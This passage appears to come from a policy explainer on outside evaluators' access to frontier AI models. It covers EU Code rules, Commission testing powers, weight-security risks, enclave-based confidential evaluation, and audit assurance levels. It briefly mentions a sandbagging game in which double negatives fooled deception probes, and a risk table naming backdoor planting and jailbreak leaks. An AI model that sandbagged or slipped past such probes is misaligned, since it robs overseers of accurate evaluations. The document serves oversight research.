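|---|---|---|
| Model access | "As appropriate": activations, gradients, logits and chain of thought; the version with the fewest safeguards | The most capable version on the market; the matching version with the fewest safeguards; the chain of thought of both, if available |
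| Information | System prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate | Not specified |
| Evaluator's data | No storage or analysis of inputs and outputs without permission | Storage and analysis only to assess and reduce systemic risk; no training on the data without permission |
| Resources | Adequate computing budget, staff and engineering support | Free access |
| Time | Long enough for the risk and the method | Not specified |

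Anthropic keeps prompts for Claude Fable 5 for 30 days. Under the rules on data, it would need the evaluator's permission to do so if an outside test formed part of the full risk assessment. After release, it could argue that it keeps the prompts to reduce systemic risk. An evaluator like ARC Prize would then still have to leave its questions on Anthropic's servers.

The Code also protects evaluators who publish after a release. If they follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, the signatory can't retaliate and normally can't delay publication more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. This limit is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's sample contract, which requires evaluators to get written approval before publishing results from a version without safeguards. But the Code and the contract may cover different evaluators, since OpenAI's terms are for assessors it has engaged.

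Appendix 3.4 of the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for "most" risks and methods. A signatory that allows less isn't automatically in breach, and a shorter period may be enough to rerun an established benchmark. A few days would be harder to justify for a new kind of test, because the time must also suit the novelty of the method.

Charnock and colleagues sometimes describe the 20 days as a requirement, which is stronger than the Code's wording. They also equate their three access levels with phrases from the Code's definition of "appropriate", matching AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. Part of their reasoning for AL1 is that signatories must give evaluators the least restricted version of the model and its chain of thought after release. Since the security risk is similar before release,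 they infer that evaluators should get the same access then.

That inference is reasonable, but the match is looser for time and activations. All three levels include at least 20 business days, far more than the roughly one week Anthropic had allowed for two Claude models, so AL1 is closer to what the Code recommends than to what developers were doing. Full access to activations and gradients comes only at AL3, although the Code already mentions both as things an evaluator may need. If a developer refused to provide activations, the dispute would be over whether they were "appropriate" for that test. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that reaching AL1 or AL2 may not be enough to comply.

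### The Commission's own power

The European Commission can also test a model itself, whether or not the developer has signed the Code. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if other information is not enough to judge whether the company is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses. It has been able to enforce this power since 2 August 2026.

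The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the Commission's powers to access models. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for the weights, the hosting infrastructure, or the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can demand as much access as the developer's employees have. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the endpoint and order the developer to switch off logging that would record its tests. These powers would address several obstacles that evaluators met when testing models under voluntary agreements or through public services.

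The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or other developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically exclude anyone, but METR and Apollo Research gained much of their experience through agreements with developers, so the Commission may have to choose between more experienced experts and those with fewer ties to the industry.

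The published rules set out the procedure but don't record any case in which the Commission has used it. None of the evaluations of Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol or the other models in the earlier cases depended on this power. Article 92 also doesn't set the timing of an evaluation relative to a model's launch, so it doesn't guarantee independent testing before public release.

### The developers' case against deep access

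Developers' most serious concern is that someone could steal the weights. A thief could run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer could not withdraw the copy. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with access to activations and gradients might reconstruct some of a model's parameters without receiving the file. A malicious evaluator could also use a helpful-only version to plan a real attack.

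Trade secrets are at risk too. An evaluator who works with several developers may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, although this doesn't show that evaluators are a common source of leaks.

Deep access also takes up staff time, because someone has to set up secure accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often just before a launch. A longer test may delay the release, or the developer may change the model so much during it that the results no longer apply.

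Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts to build a matrix of security risks. The matrix gives an indicative severity rating for each combination of seven risks and six types of access, which range from sending prompts to working with model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. The table lists the seven risks, with an illustrative example and a possible protection for each.

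| Risk | Example | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | An attacker copies the weights from an evaluator's server | Keep the weights on the developer's hardware |
| Capability reconstruction | A competitor uses detailed outputs to imitate the model | Limit the amount and type of output |
| Model manipulation | Someone uses fine-tuning access to plant a backdoor | Let evaluators train only a separate copy |
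| Jailbreak or safety bypass | A list of successful jailbreaks leaks | Encrypt the list and restrict who can read it |
| Accidental exposure | An evaluator publishes a confidential detail by mistake | Check the draft for confidential facts |
| Credential compromise | An attacker steals an API key, as happened to METR | Require a second proof of identity |
| Access persistence | An account still works after the test has ended | Make accounts expire automatically |

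Hurel and colleagues also divide responsibility for the protections between developers and evaluators. This is useful because a developer who names a specific risk can look for a protection against it instead of refusing access altogether. The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates of theft or leakage. They cover only closed models and non-government evaluators, so they don't directly apply to UK AISI's tests or the Commission's evaluations.

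Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as monitored rooms, temporary accounts and a single contact person for the evaluator. These methods are better at protecting trade secrets and limiting demands on staff time than at dealing with theft of the weights, because a contract can't recover a stolen model. It is safer never to give the evaluator a copy of the weights.

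### How confidential computing works

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) call access "de facto white-box" when evaluators can run any analysis on a model without copying its parameters. They preferred evaluations on the developer's premises but considered them infeasible at the time. METR has since begun working inside Anthropic, which still requires Anthropic to trust METR's staff and METR to trust Anthropic's computers.

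Confidential computing replaces some of that trust with hardware. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes combining it with a controlled interface to the model's internals and a filter on what leaves the system. In outline, a test could work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator choose a server with a secure enclave, a protected area whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the server's owner can't read it.
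2. The evaluator writes a test program, and the developer checks that it can't export the weights. Both sides calculate the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The enclave loads the program. The processor then produces an attestation, which is a statement of the hash of the loaded software, signed with a key linked to the chip's manufacturer.
4. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with their own. If everything matches, the developer releases the key that decrypts the weights, and the evaluator releases the key to the test questions.
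5. The program runs the model on the questions. It can ask the interface for particular signals, such as a probe's reading at one layer, but not for the weights themselves.
6. The filter lets out only the results that both sides agreed on, such as a score for each test.

The evaluator can test the model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions to the developer. ARC Prize could in principle have tested Fable 5 this way without leaving its puzzles in Anthropic's logs.

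The filter is good at preventing bulk theft. If a closed model's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, as Kimi K3's do, and the filter allows one megabyte of results a day, an evaluator who used the whole allowance to copy out the weights would need about 3,800 years.

The same limit would rule out exporting raw activations. A model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, generates two megabytes of activations per token. A 50,000-token transcript would produce 100 gigabytes. A probe that runs inside the enclave and returns a two-byte score per token would output only 100 kilobytes for the same transcript.

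A limit on the size of the results protects trade secrets much less, because the number of layers in a model fits into a single byte. To protect such details, someone also has to check what the results reveal. The developer also has to review the test program, and may learn from it how the evaluator looks for deception, even though the questions stay hidden. A reviewer whom both sides trust could reduce this problem, but would also need access to sensitive material.

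Attestation can show that the enclave loaded a file with a particular fingerprint, but not that customers use the same model. The developer could also attest to the fingerprint on its public service, or the evaluator could use Model Equality Testing to compare replies from the enclave and that service. Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the hardware's defences against physical attack.

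### Trials so far

*Frontier AI Auditing* mentions a trial in which Anthropic and UK AISI used secure enclaves on NVIDIA H100 accelerators, with software from OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools. They tested only small systems that were not in commercial use. The paper doesn't give the size of these systems or how much the protection slowed them down. The trial is evidence that the approach can work, but it doesn't show what a full set of tests on a leading model would cost.

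Views differ on how ready the technology is. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls the hardware layer production-ready, but acknowledges that developers and evaluators still have to build and test the interface to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that privacy tools in general probably needed to become more efficient for large computations, and that secure enclaves required all parties to be online at the same time. These views can be partly reconciled, because a processor can be ready for ordinary confidential work before anyone has built the software for inspecting a very large model inside it. The Code already lists confidential computing as a way to protect unreleased weights during use, so some signatories may already have part of the equipment for that purpose.

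### Which tests would fit in an enclave

Confidential computing is best for tests that the evaluator can specify in advance:

| Test | Would it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Private benchmark | Yes | The program can mark the answers and return a score |
| Probes of internal activations | Yes, if the method is fixed | The probe can run inside and return only its readings |
| Fine-tuning with a set method | Probably | The program can train a copy and return the change in score, but training needs much more memory |
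| Long agent task | Partly | A simulated network can run inside, but open internet access would create a way out for data |
| Safeguard test | Only if the developer includes its filters | The weights alone don't reproduce the public service |
| Open-ended investigation | Poorly | The evaluator needs to read unexpected details and change the plan |

The sandbagging game shows why open-ended work is difficult. An enclave that returned only an average deception score might have revealed that something was wrong with the probes, but not that double negatives were triggering them.

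An evaluator could ask for more detailed results after each run, but every new program would need approval. If approval took one business day, a 20-day window would allow at most 20 experiments in sequence. The developer could approve a flexible set of tools in advance, which would speed up the work but make it harder to know what an evaluator might extract. An enclave also can't replace interviews or access to incident records, so it would complement embedded evaluators.

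### Stating what a conclusion rests on

Readers of an audit also need to know how much the evaluator relied on the developer's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. These levels differ from Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which describe the access an evaluator received, and they apply to the company as well as the model.

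| Level | Time and access | Possible conclusion | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions; written statements from the company | Standard tests found no sign of a particular danger | Abilities that need better elicitation; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access; samples of training logs; decision records; interviews across the company | The company's tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
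| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | The company kept to its commitments, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

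By these definitions, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was close to AAL-1, because it relied on an API, the chain of thought and OpenAI's own statements. The incident reports METR received are more typical of AAL-2. But calling the evaluation AAL-2 would be misleading, because METR didn't have months of access or broad interviews with staff.

Open-weight models don't fit these levels well, just as they don't fit AL1 to AL3. An evaluator who downloads GLM-5.2 gets the white-box access of AAL-3, but not the written statements from the company or the list of key staff that even AAL-1 calls for.

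*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. It estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Several of its authors work for organisations that do auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

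*Frontier AI Auditing* said in January 2026 that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and governments invested heavily. AAL-4 relies on hardware attestation across a company's computers, but the only enclave trial the paper describes covered small test systems.
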